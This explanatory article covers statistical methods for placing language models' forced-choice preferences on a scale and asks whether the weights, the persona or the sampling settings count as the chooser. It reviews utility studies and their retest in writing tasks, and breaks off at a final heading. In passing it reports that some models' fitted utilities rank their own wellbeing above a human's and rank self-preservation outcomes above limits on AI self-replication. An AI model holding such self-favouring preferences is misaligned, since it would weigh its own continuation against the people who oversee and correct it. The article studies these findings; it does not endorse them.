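# Which actor is being scaled when a language model's choices shift with persona and prompt

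## How forced choices become positions, and what can count as one actor

Researchers who want to know what a large language model favours often borrow a method from psychology and political science. They ask the model many questions of the form "A or B?" and fit a statistical model that turns the answers into numbers on a scale. Psychologists mostly use such numbers to describe the options, such as how much more a person likes one outcome than another. Political scientists use them to describe the people who choose, as when they place senators from left to right by their votes. Either way, the analyst has to know whose choices were recorded. This is obvious for a senator but not for a language model, because the same program can answer as a polite assistant in one conversation and as a retired colonel in the next.

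In a made-up case, an analyst asks one model a hundred times whether a city should spend a budget surplus on buses or on a tax cut, and the model picks buses 80 times. The analyst then adds an instruction to answer as a shopkeeper who distrusts the city council and asks another hundred times. This time the model picks buses 30 times. If the analyst combines both rounds in one row of a results table, the model chose buses 110 times out of 200, a rate of 55% that neither round produced. Using two rows keeps the 80% and the 30% separate, but then the analyst can no longer report a single preference for "the model", and a third instruction would need a third row.

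### The parts of a configuration

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same afterwards. A *model version* is a set of weights released under a name, such as Claude Opus 4.6, although providers sometimes change the weights and keep the name. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions about tone, task or role that whoever deploys the model can place before the conversation. The *persona* is the character the model answers as. The shopkeeper persona came from a system prompt, but training can also produce a persona. The *default assistant* is the persona that appears when no prompt asks for one. The first hundred answers about buses therefore also came from a persona, though the analyst didn't write it.

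A prompt can change the model's task without changing its character. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, call this the *deployment context*. The model has to choose between A and B while writing, for example, a news article or a school essay. They distinguish this from persona because a writing task does not tell the model to be somebody else. The distinction is less clear for some tasks, such as a video blog script that the model has to write in the first person as the user who will deliver it.

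Answers can vary even when the weights and the whole prompt stay the same. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely text. On many models, another setting controls whether the model writes out some reasoning before it answers. Such settings make up the *sampling configuration*.

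The question format and the scoring rule together form the *instrument*. In a *forced choice*, the model must answer with one of the options on offer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe two outcomes, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allow only "A" or "B" as the reply. Their outcomes range from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Here, to "choose" or "prefer" an outcome means only to output its letter. Because the order of the options can sway the answer, the researchers present each pair in both orders and add up the counts. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each outcome in a pair 50% of the time, so this method can't distinguish it from an indifferent model. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this pattern "position lock".

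### Three candidates for a row

The *unit of scaling*, or actor, is whatever gets one row in the table and so one estimated place on the scale. If each set of weights gets one row, every answer from a model version counts as evidence about a single actor. Differences between personas and tasks are then unwanted variation to average out, much as a pollster averages over interviewers. Mazeika and colleagues take roughly this approach and fit one set of utilities to each model.

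The second candidate is the prompted persona. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), a method in which language models judge one another's answers, defines a "model" as a language model paired with a persona prompt. If the prompt is empty, the default assistant answers. Crossing five language models with five personas, including a utilitarian and a Taoist, gave 25 rows. Using pairs is cautious because it doesn't assume that either the language model or the persona alone is the actor. If the persona is the real actor, the Taoist should have the same position whichever language model plays it, and its five rows could then be merged into one.

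A third option is to give each sampling configuration its own row, labeled with the weights, prompt, temperature and reasoning setting. The argument for this is that the same weights under the same prompt choose differently when the settings change, so the weights and prompt alone do not identify a single chooser.

Philosophers have proposed other boundaries. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to virtual entities bound to a thread of conversation, and *The Artificial Self* describes coherent boundaries at the instance, the model and the persona. A thread would work poorly as a row in the data because studies of forced choice usually ask each question in a fresh conversation. Each thread would then contribute only one answer, which is not enough to place an actor on a scale.

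### From choices to utilities

*Scaling* means estimating places on a common scale from a table of choices. The usual tool is a random utility model. Every option *i* has a *utility* $u_i$, a number that stays the same from one question to the next. When a question sets *i* against *j*, chance adds a noise term to each, $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$. The actor picks *i* if

$$u_i + \varepsilon_i > u_j + \varepsilon_j .$$

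The noise is different for each question. Over many repeats, the option with higher utility wins more often, and its share of wins approaches 100% as the gap between the two utilities widens.

The shape of the noise settles the formula. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the rule leads to the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give it as

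$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}} .$$

Suppose buses have a utility of 1.0 for some actor and the tax cut has a utility of 0.2. The gap is 0.8, so the actor should pick buses with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 1/1.449 \approx 0.69$, or about 69% of the time. Fitting reverses this calculation. An analyst who sees 69 choices for buses in 100 takes the natural logarithm of 69/31 and gets a gap of 0.80. With many options, the software searches for the utilities that make all the observed choices jointly most likely.

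Noise in the shape of an ordinary bell curve gives the Thurstonian model, the one that Mazeika and colleagues fit. Each option *i* has a mean utility $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i-m_j}{\sqrt{v_i+v_j}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With the same means, 1.0 and 0.2, and both variances at 1, the fraction is 0.57 and the probability is 71%. The variances give the model some extra flexibility. Raising the variance of the tax cut's utility to 4 lowers the probability to 64%, although neither mean has changed. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) grew out of a question at a poster session about why anyone would choose one of these models over the other. According to Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, the choice between the two curves makes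 little practical difference, at least for placing legislators.

Some studies calculate log odds directly from the model's probabilities instead of counting repeated answers. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) does this for the letters "A" and "B", with a separate value for each question and persona. The software divides the log odds by the temperature. Log odds of 0.8 mean a 69% chance of "A" at a temperature of 1; at 0.5 they become 1.6, which means 83%. Halving the temperature therefore doubles every gap in utility but leaves the order of the options unchanged. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the likelier letter, and Bradley–Terry can then fail because, as Fang and colleagues point out, the estimated utility of an option that beats all its rivals grows without limit. If the model reasons before it answers, temperature also changes the reasoning,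 so its effect is no longer a simple division of the log odds.

Bradley–Terry summarizes the 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes with 499 free numbers. This summary can be accurate only if an actor that usually picks *i* over *j* and *j* over *k* also picks *i* over *k* at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. Pooling several personas into one row can break this rule even when each persona obeys it. Suppose one persona always ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, and the row contains equal numbers of answers from each. Then A beats B in two thirds of the answers, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for a single actor with no preference among them.

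Random utility models treat such inconsistencies as noise around one ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt this even for fixed weights under a fixed prompt, and fit a mixture of several orderings to a single model's repeated answers. If they are right, a row can contain more than one ranking even after the analyst has fixed everything that can be fixed.

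### Utilities of options and positions of actors

Utilities describe options from the standpoint of one actor. Ten actors produce ten lists, and each list comes from that actor's choices alone. A *position* describes an actor relative to other actors, and it takes a joint fit of all the rows. The standard example is the table of roll-call votes, with lawmakers in the rows and bills in the columns. Gerrish and Blei write the chance that lawmaker *u* votes yes on bill *d* as

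$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_u a_d + b_d)}} .$$

Here $x_u$ is the lawmaker's position. The bill has a polarity $a_d$, which measures how sharply it separates the two ends of the scale, and a popularity $b_d$, which raises or lowers everyone's chance of a yes. On a bill with a polarity of 1 and a popularity of 0, a lawmaker at +0.8 votes yes 69% of the time. The curve is the Bradley–Terry curve again, with the product of position and polarity where the gap in utility used to be. (Chatbot leaderboards put the formula to yet another use. There the language models are the options, and people choose between their answers.)

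The formula gives each lawmaker one position for all bills, and this can fail even with humans. The model that Gerrish and Blei fitted to the US House of 2009–2010 reproduced 98% of all votes. But it reproduced only 80.0% of the votes cast by Ron Paul, a Republican who opposed military engagements abroad, and 83.3% of those cast by Baron Hill, a Democrat who supported gun rights. To fix this, they kept one row per lawmaker and added a small correction for each issue, so that a lawmaker can sit to the right on taxation and further left on health. The same algebra would suit a language model, with a base position for the weights and a correction for each persona.

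### Shift, stretch and anchors

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two utilities, so adding 5 to every utility leaves its predictions unchanged. Choices therefore can't determine the absolute values of the utilities, and analysts set the zero point by convention, for example by making the utilities sum to zero. They also need a chain of comparisons linking every option to every other. If two sets of options are never compared with each other, the choices don't determine how the utilities in one set compare with those in the other.

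The spread of the scale is arbitrary too, for a different reason. Bradley–Terry measures utilities in units of noise and assumes the same amount of noise for every actor. Suppose one actor has utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for three options, and another has 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The first picks its top option over its bottom one 98% of the time, and the second does so 60% of the time. The analyst cannot tell from the choices alone whether the second actor has weaker preferences or the same preferences with ten times the noise. If the software then rescales each list to the same spread, as many programs do, the two lists become identical. Bacon and Lenk (2012), in *Augmenting discrete-choice data to identify common preference scales for inter-subject analyses*, met this problem in consumer research. They could use choices to rank the options for each person, but not to compare how strongly different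 people felt. They had to add ratings to recover a common scale.

Positions have the same weakness. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, consider senators and survey respondents who answer entirely different questions. Any set of senators' positions $x^*$ can turn into another by a shift and a stretch,

$$x = \delta_1 + \delta_2 x^* ,$$

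and the data fit equally well for every value of $\delta_1$ and every nonzero $\delta_2$, because the polarity and popularity of the senators' questions absorb the change. Senators can be compared with senators and respondents with respondents, but a senator at +0.8 may stand to the left or the right of a respondent at +0.8. The two groups need an anchor: some questions that both answer, or some people who belong to both and hold the same position in each.

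A question can serve as an anchor only if it has the same polarity and popularity in both groups, and identical wording doesn't guarantee that. One shared question is enough to work out the shift and the stretch, but checking them takes several, which should all imply the same two constants. Lewis and Tausanovitch ran that check on two well-known datasets that place American politicians and voters on one scale, and the shared questions failed it in both. With language models, it is easy to ask every unit the same question, but less certain that the question works the same way for each. For example, a question about property rights for AI systems may separate left from right among prompted human characters, while the default assistant's answer follows whatever its training taught it to output about AI.

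Comparisons over time also need anchors. American interest groups score members of Congress each year on a new selection of votes, and Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, warn that the underlying scales "can shift and stretch" as the selection changes. They corrected for this with a method similar to a price index. The corrected scores of one liberal group, Americans for Democratic Action, show the average member becoming more liberal from 1947 to 1994 and then moving back towards conservatism. The uncorrected scores are not a valid guide to such trends. For successive versions of a language model, a natural anchor is an old version that the analyst can still query with the new questions, since its position should stay the same if its weights have not changed. The analyst loses this anchor when the provider withdraws the version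 or alters the weights behind the name.

### Two versions, two personas

Suppose an analyst tests two versions of a model, each as the default assistant and under one prompted persona, and places all four results on one properly anchored scale. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Default assistant | Prompted persona | Share of answers from the default | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
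| Version 1 | +0.8 | −1.2 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Version 2 | +1.0 | −0.9 | 50% | 0.05 |

The default assistant rises by 0.2 from version 1 to version 2, and the persona rises by 0.3, but the average falls from 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−1.2) = 0.40 to 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = 0.05. An analyst who gives each version one row would report a drop of 0.35, although only the default assistant's share of the answers fell in the table. The raw choices show the same reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. On a question with a polarity of 1 and a popularity of 0, the rate of yes rises from 69% to 73% for the default assistant and from 23% to 29% for the persona, but falls from 60% to 51% in the pooled data.

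If version 1's positions stay fixed, changing the mix from 80% default to 50% lowers the average from 0.40 to −0.20. Substituting version 2's positions at the new mix raises it by 0.25, to 0.05. With the mix held at 80% for both versions, the average would have risen from 0.40 to 0.62. If the data for version 1 stay at 80% default, the reported trend is a rise when more than about 68% of version 2's answers come from the default assistant, and a fall when fewer do. The mix can change for ordinary reasons: the second study may have used more persona prompts, or the answers may come from logs of a service whose users had taken up role-play in the meantime.

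Using two rows per version avoids the problem, provided that the analyst fits all four rows together. If the analyst instead fits each version separately and standardises its two positions to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, both versions come out at exactly +1 and −1, and both the rise and the fall disappear.

### What would favour each unit

A unit should get its own row if its position stays the same when everything else about the configuration changes. The weights pass this test if one version keeps its position across personas, deployment contexts and sampling settings, while other versions have different positions. Rewording the question is a weak test because it changes neither the character nor the task. Trhlik and colleagues varied the task for this reason, and came to interpret fitted utilities as measurements that hold for a given context.

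The persona would be the better candidate for the actor if the same description led to the same position on different weights, and different descriptions led to different positions on the same weights. The sampling configuration needs its own row if positions change with temperature or reasoning while the weights and prompt stay the same. Positions merely spreading further apart would be poor evidence for that, since a lower temperature widens every gap without changing what the model favours. A change in the order of options or actors would be stronger evidence.

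"Holds" has to mean holds within sampling error. A gap of 0.80 estimated from a hundred independent answers to one question has a standard error of about 0.22, as large as the default assistant's rise between the two invented versions. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 1,900 answers. Repeating the question at a temperature of zero does not help, because the model mostly returns the same letter.

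The evidence may also be mixed, with models' positions shifting while their order stays the same. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* switched the language of the prompts, for instance, and found that the models' choice rates moved by about 0.20 on average while Claude Opus and Claude Haiku stayed in the same order. A result like that would support a row for the weights in a study that only ranks models, but not in one that reports a model's position.

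Studies often summarize these comparisons with a *variance share* (η²), the fraction of the variation in scores that one factor, such as model or prompt, accounts for. The remainder can include an *interaction*, variation that arises when different models respond differently to the same prompt. In the invented example, the persona lowers version 1's score by 2.0 and version 2's by 1.9, so the interaction is small, and the newer version scores higher under any mix of prompts that is the same for both versions. If version 2's persona scored −1.5 instead of −0.9, the default assistant would still rise by 0.2 but the persona would fall by 0.3. With the same mix for both versions, the average would then rise only if the default assistant supplied more than 60% of the answers. The weights would have no single trend, and the analyst would have to report the two personas separately.

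## One utility function per model, retested in five writing tasks

Mazeika and colleagues treated each model version as a single actor, and their results make that choice look reasonable. They fitted one set of Thurstonian utilities to the choices of each of 23 language models and found that the fit was better for more capable models. They took this as evidence that the models have value systems of their own. The following year, Trhlik and colleagues put similar questions to five models in the middle of a writing task, such as a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of the options stayed the same, but many of the finer rankings changed, and the trade-offs between options often shifted by a factor of two or more.

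### Evidence for one set of utilities per model

The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Asking about every pair would have taken too many queries, so they began with a random selection of pairs and fitted provisional utilities. They then asked mainly about outcomes that had similar provisional utilities and had rarely come up so far, and refitted the utilities. For most experiments, they sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

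One sign of coherence is a lack of cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively, and their fitted utilities predicted more of the choices left out of the fit. Most of these comparisons rank the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

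Coherent choices under one prompt don't show whether the model or a persona is making them, because a prompted persona can be coherent too. To draw a political map in the same paper, the researchers prompted one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with lines such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted separate utilities for each simulated politician. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. Each politician has a separate point on the map, although the same weights produced them all. The researchers thus treat the persona as the actor for politicians and the model version as the actor everywhere else.

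The researchers also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between goods. For each good *X*, such as lives in a particular country, they asked about several quantities *N* and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X .$$

Setting two such curves equal gives the number of units of *X* that match one unit of *Y*:

$$N_X = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a_X} .$$

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one life in Japan had about the same value as ten lives in the United States. The curves also put the model's own wellbeing above a middle-class American's.

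Exchange rates of this kind can change a lot when the choices change only a little. Suppose that $a_X$ is 0.5 and the gap $b_Y - b_X$ is 1.15. One unit of *Y* is then worth $e^{2.3} \approx 10$ units of *X*. If the gap shrinks to 0.80, the rate falls to $e^{1.6} \approx 5$. With a variance of 1 for each outcome, this halving of the rate corresponds to a drop from 79% to 71% in the chance of picking one unit of *Y* over one unit of *X*.

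The researchers checked whether the utilities depended on the prompt, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They asked the questions in seven languages, added typos and odd capitalization, reworded the question, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the question after long logs of software work. The utilities correlated strongly across all of these changes, and their correlation across sampling temperatures was above 0.99.

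None of these changes made the choice part of the model's task. The software logs include a request for a bug fix, but the question that follows is unrelated to the bug. The correlation is also a lenient measure because it covers the whole set of outcomes. It stays high as long as the model prefers windfalls to disasters, even if its preferences among outcomes of similar value change.

### The same questions inside a writing task

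Trhlik and colleagues mainly varied the task. A line before each question set the deployment context, such as "You are writing a reddit post", and a line after it told the model to write in that context and make a choice. The model could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, before naming its choice on the last line. The four writing tasks were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. A fifth, neutral version asked only for a comparison and a choice.

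Writing tasks differ in several ways, including how formal the text is, who will read it and whether the writer uses the first person. The experiment can therefore show that the task matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

The two experiments tested five models: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Qwen3-30B from the Chinese company Alibaba, Mistral Small 4 from the French company Mistral, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. Together the models made over 1.2 million choices. In the first experiment, they compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, such as life expectancy, had factual or nearly factual answers. Francisco Kerche and colleagues had earlier audited GPT-4o-mini, found a bias towards the Global North (roughly the world's richer countries), and treated it as a fixed feature of the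 model. The second experiment repeated the utility study with 50 outcomes.

### Context compared with paraphrase and temperature

The country experiment lets us directly compare the effect of changing the context with the effects of smaller changes, though only for Llama-3.3-70B. For each trait and each pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the pattern of winners across the 105 pairs of countries differed between the two contexts. They excluded choices that changed when the order of the options was reversed. They then ran the same test to compare two wordings of the same prompt, and to compare lower temperatures with a temperature of 1.

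| What changed | Tests | Significant at the 5% level | Expected if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 60 | 22 (37%) | 3 |
| Wording | 30 | 3 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 (5%) | 7.5 |

The last column follows from the 5% significance level, at which a test gives a false alarm one time in 20. The result for temperature is about what chance would produce. The three hits for wording are also unremarkable, since chance would produce at least three about one time in five if the tests were independent. Context produced about seven times as many hits as chance would. The test may also miss some changes, because opposite shifts on different pairs of countries can cancel out.

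Context also had a larger effect than wording when measured by the size of the change, which a count of significant tests doesn't show. On average, the new wording moved a country by 0.36 places out of 15, while a new context moved it by 1.03 places on the subjective traits, and by as many as six. When the researchers repeated the comparison of contexts with the new wording, 31 of the 60 tests were significant, so the effect doesn't depend on one phrasing. The other four models had between 15 and 33 significant tests out of 60.

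The bias towards the Global North also depended on the task. The researchers measured it as the gap between the average rank of the eight southern countries and that of the seven northern ones. The largest possible gap is 7.5 places, which would mean every northern country ranked above every southern one. On the subjective traits, Llama-3.3-70B's gap was 2.68 places under the neutral prompt but 0.67 in a vlog script, so an audit that used only vlog scripts would have found little bias. Rewording the prompt changed the gap by at most 0.33 places.

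All five models leaned more towards the Global North under the neutral prompt than they did on average, and more towards the Global South in the vlog. They also differed in their overall lean, with Mistral, Qwen and Claude favouring the Global South on subjective traits. This pattern would not be a problem for a study that only ranks models, provided that each context shifts all the models by a similar amount. The evidence that the models shifted in the same direction is strong, but it is less clear that they shifted by similar amounts.

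### How a stable order hides movement

For the utility experiment, Trhlik and colleagues chose outcomes from six domains: money, human life, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. They asked about every pair 20 times in each context, ten times in each order, and fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. To make the sets comparable, they fixed the utility of "No change from the current state occurs" at zero in each.

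The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96. That sounds like near-perfect agreement, but it leaves room for a good deal of movement. If $d_i$ is the number of places that outcome *i* moves between two rankings of *n* outcomes, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

With 50 outcomes and a correlation of 0.96, the squared changes in rank add up to about 833, or 16.7 per outcome. The square root of 16.7 is about 4, so the correlation would be the same if every outcome had moved about four places up or down. The average move in the data was 2.5 places, so a minority of outcomes moved much further.

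After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found a significant change of rank in 21.9% of all comparisons between two contexts, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one pair of contexts. The second figure is higher partly because five contexts make ten pairs, so each outcome was compared ten times.

The broad order holds because it rests on large differences. No writing task made nuclear war preferable to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The human-life domain, however, contains 14 outcomes: one averted death and one added year of healthy life in each of seven world regions. These are so alike that a small change in utility can reorder them. The rank correlation within this domain between the two contexts that agreed least averaged 0.71 across the models and was as low as 0.42 for Qwen. The average for world events was 0.92. This matters for the original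 claims, because a finding that a model values lives in one country above lives in another depends on differences within such a domain.

The researchers also count self-preservation among the least stable domains, but the evidence for this is weaker. The domain has only four outcomes, so swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation to 0.8. Llama-8B, Llama-70B and Qwen kept the four in the same order in every context. Mistral and Claude reordered them, although in all five models some of the four moved relative to the other 46 outcomes.

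The local changes between writing tasks are large enough to reverse the answer to some questions that interest safety researchers. One outcome was that an AI system "is prevented from autonomous replication and self-modification". In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked this outcome above averting a single death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

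The table below compares the five models. The fourth column gives the average move between two contexts, and the last gives the median shift in exchange rates, which the next part explains.

| Model | Significant country tests (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank | Average move (places of 50) | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 44% | 2.7 | 1.69-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 60% | 1.5 | 2.15-fold |
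| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 70% | 3.0 | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.9 | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 2.6 | 3.68-fold |

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context grows with capability, since the small Llama had the fewest significant changes and Claude the most. But outcomes moved almost twice as far on average in the small Llama as in the large one, which doesn't fit this well. The small model's answers were probably noisier, which would move its ranks more by chance and make real differences between contexts harder to detect. The retest would then be consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale, because a model can be highly consistent within each context and still differ between contexts.

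### Exchange rates and the zero point

Trhlik and colleagues calculated the absolute ratio of utilities, $|\mu_A/\mu_B|$, for every pair of outcomes in each of the five contexts, then divided each pair's largest ratio by its smallest. The median shift was 2.47-fold, averaged over the five medians in the table. The typical difference between any two contexts was smaller, at about 1.55-fold.

The ratio of utilities differs from what Mazeika and colleagues called an exchange rate, which counts units of goods and comes from curves over several quantities. The retest has no such curve for lives because it includes an averted death in each region at only one quantity. Shifting the zero point by adding 1 to every utility also changes nearly every ratio but leaves the original exchange rates unchanged, because the addition cancels in $b_Y - b_X$. The retest thus casts doubt on the original exchange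 rates but doesn't measure how much they would change.

The ratio is also too sensitive to small changes when the utility in its denominator is near zero. Suppose *A* has a utility of 2.0 in two contexts, while *B* falls from 1.00 to 0.95. The ratio rises from 2.00 to 2.11, about 5%. If *B* instead falls from 0.10 to 0.05, an equally small change, the ratio doubles from 20 to 40. As *B* approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. The measure also ignores sign, so if *B* then drops to −0.05, the ratio is 40 again, even though *B* has gone from slightly better than no change to slightly worse.

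The anchor can also move. Suppose *A* has a utility of 2 and *B* has a utility of 1, with "no change" fixed at zero. If the status quo becomes less preferred by 1 in another context, resetting it to zero raises *A* to 3 and *B* to 2. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.5, although the model chooses between *A* and *B* exactly as before. Something like this may have happened with Mistral, which strongly disfavoured the status quo when writing for Reddit. Mistral also has the most extreme ratios of the five models, with a shift of 155-fold or more for one pair of outcomes in 20.

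As a partial check, the researchers recalculated the shifts with receiving $1 million or $100 million as the denominator, since the utilities of both outcomes should be far from zero. The average shifts were then 1.92-fold and 2.09-fold. Near-zero denominators therefore explain most of the extreme shifts, but not the typical shift of about twofold. Part of that shift may still come from the money outcomes, because Claude's ranking of them changed considerably on Reddit, where owing money ranked higher.

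Some of the remaining shift must be sampling error, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. If repeated estimates of a ratio scattered by 10%, the largest of five would typically exceed the smallest by about a quarter even if context had no effect. The researchers ran their paraphrase and temperature controls only on the country questions, so there is no baseline for how much the exchange rates vary when the context stays the same.

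The results also depend on whether the model writes anything before answering. When Qwen had to answer immediately, its median shift fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. Immediate answers are closer to the original study's one-letter format, so the twofold shift may mostly describe choices that follow a piece of writing. When Llama-3.3-70B answered the country questions immediately, context had a smaller but steadier effect on its northern bias. The difference in bias between the neutral prompt and the vlog halved, from 2.01 places to 0.97, while the number of significant tests rose from 22 to 41.

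### The neutral prompt as one more context

The retest gives little support for keeping a single row per model on the grounds that the neutral prompt reveals the model's own position and each writing task distorts it. If the neutral prompt were a midpoint from which the tasks depart in different directions, it should have been closer to each task than the tasks were to one another. In the utility experiment, outcomes moved by an average of 2.4 places between the neutral prompt and the news, school or vlog context, but by only 2.0 places among those three contexts. Reddit was the most distant context, at about 3.0 places from the others, and the neutral prompt was the second most distant.

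Trhlik and colleagues analysed the text that the models wrote before choosing a country. Under the neutral prompt, it was formal and essay-like, with more hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "seems", than in any other context, so the prose was not neutral either. It otherwise closely resembled the news articles. Llama-3.3-70B's northern bias on the country questions was also nearly the same in these two contexts, at 2.68 and 2.61 places, and the vlog was the outlier. Calling the neutral prompt an outlier therefore fits the utilities better than the rest of the data.

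A position measured under the neutral prompt is a valid measure of how the default assistant answers a bare question. It can't be used as the model's average across tasks, because that average depends on how often people use the model for each task.

### Personas and versions in the retest

Trhlik and colleagues deliberately assigned no persona, so each model's results concern one set of weights and, nominally, one character. It is less clear whether the character stayed the same across tasks. In the Reddit task, Claude's choices shifted towards owing money and towards a crash in the housing market, possibly because the model chose what a typical Reddit user might write or what would make a livelier post. The researchers leave open whether a new context changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expects. If only the prediction changes, the fitted utilities would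 partly describe an imagined author, and a deployment context would act as an unstated persona.

An explicit persona can have a much larger effect than a deployment context. In Llama-3.3-70B, which Mazeika and colleagues used to simulate politicians, the correlation between two personas fell as low as 0.13. Across deployment contexts, the correlation averaged 0.96 for the five models in the retest. The two studies used different outcomes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

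The retest didn't compare successive versions either. Its two Llama models belong to neighbouring generations but differ almost ninefold in size, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the new release. The original study came closest to testing a version change when Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further to imitate the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Further training can therefore change a model's choices, but neither study shows whether an ordinary update changes them more than a new writing task does.

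In a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues did measure how much of the variation came from the model and how much from the context. Nine models wrote free-form texts on 100 topics, and software scored the texts for 11 emotions and personality traits. On average, the model accounted for 40% of the variation in the scores, the context for 40% and the interaction between them for 20%. The balance depended on the trait, with context accounting for 72% of the variation in fear and the model for 69% of the variation in disgust.

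These shares may not hold for forced choices. The texts differed very little in absolute terms, and two of the nine models had no training as assistants. The shares also depend on which models and writing tasks the researcher includes, since adding a more unusual model would raise the model's share and adding a more unusual task would raise the share of context.

### Who asks, and how

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, describes an experiment that tested for similar effects using 3,600 tasks. Most were everyday requests, such as coding or writing, and some were harmful or gave the model unusual freedom. Anthropic gave the model two tasks at a time and had it complete the one it preferred. The company then converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and work much like the Bradley–Terry model.

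The company changed the question's framing in five ways to see how much this affected the ratings. One version was more casual and didn't require the model to complete the task. Another told the model that other AI agents would handle whatever it left over. The last three asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Excluding the "helpful" version, the ratings correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89. The helpfulness ratings correlated with the standard ones at only 0.48.

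Anthropic concludes that the preferences are "relatively robust to rewording". Trhlik and colleagues cite the same system card as evidence that preferences shift substantially with who asks and how. Both descriptions are consistent with the correlations. At a correlation of 0.73, one set of ratings accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The correlation of 0.48 is weak evidence of instability, however, because which task is most helpful is a different question from which one the model prefers. The retest's outcomes included nuclear war and a gift of $100 million, and such extremes keep a correlation high in a way that a list of mostly everyday requests can't. The lower correlations here therefore don't show that framing mattered more than the writing tasks did in the retest.

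The evidence on whether answers depend on who asks comes from interviews rather than forced choices. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 interview Mythos Preview about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory. Claude Opus 4.6 conducted around 50 interviews on each topic, varying its persona, style and follow-up questions. A language model judge rated the final answers on a topic as highly consistent. In separate interviews, the interviewer pushed towards a positive or a negative view. Mythos Preview's answers shifted somewhat in that direction but usually kept the same core position. Earlier models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were less consistent and easier to lead.

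If that trend continued, one row per version would become a better approximation with each release. However, *Fable and Mythos*, thezvi's commentary on a later model called Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model's interview answers were reasonably robust to framing, but less so than those of Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes them as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. An analyst who treated them as separate models could mistake a difference in safeguards for a difference in values.

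## Two political-compass audits that assign the variation to opposite sources

Two 2026 audits of political position seem to disagree about whether a model's answers depend more on the model or on the prompt, though they have a questionnaire in common. In one, the model accounts for 90–98% of the variation in political scores, and the wording of the prompt for less than 2%. In the other, the prompted persona accounts for about 90%, and the model for less than 3%. Both results can be correct, because the prompt's share of the variation depends on which prompts each team chose to vary.

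### Ten wordings of the same request

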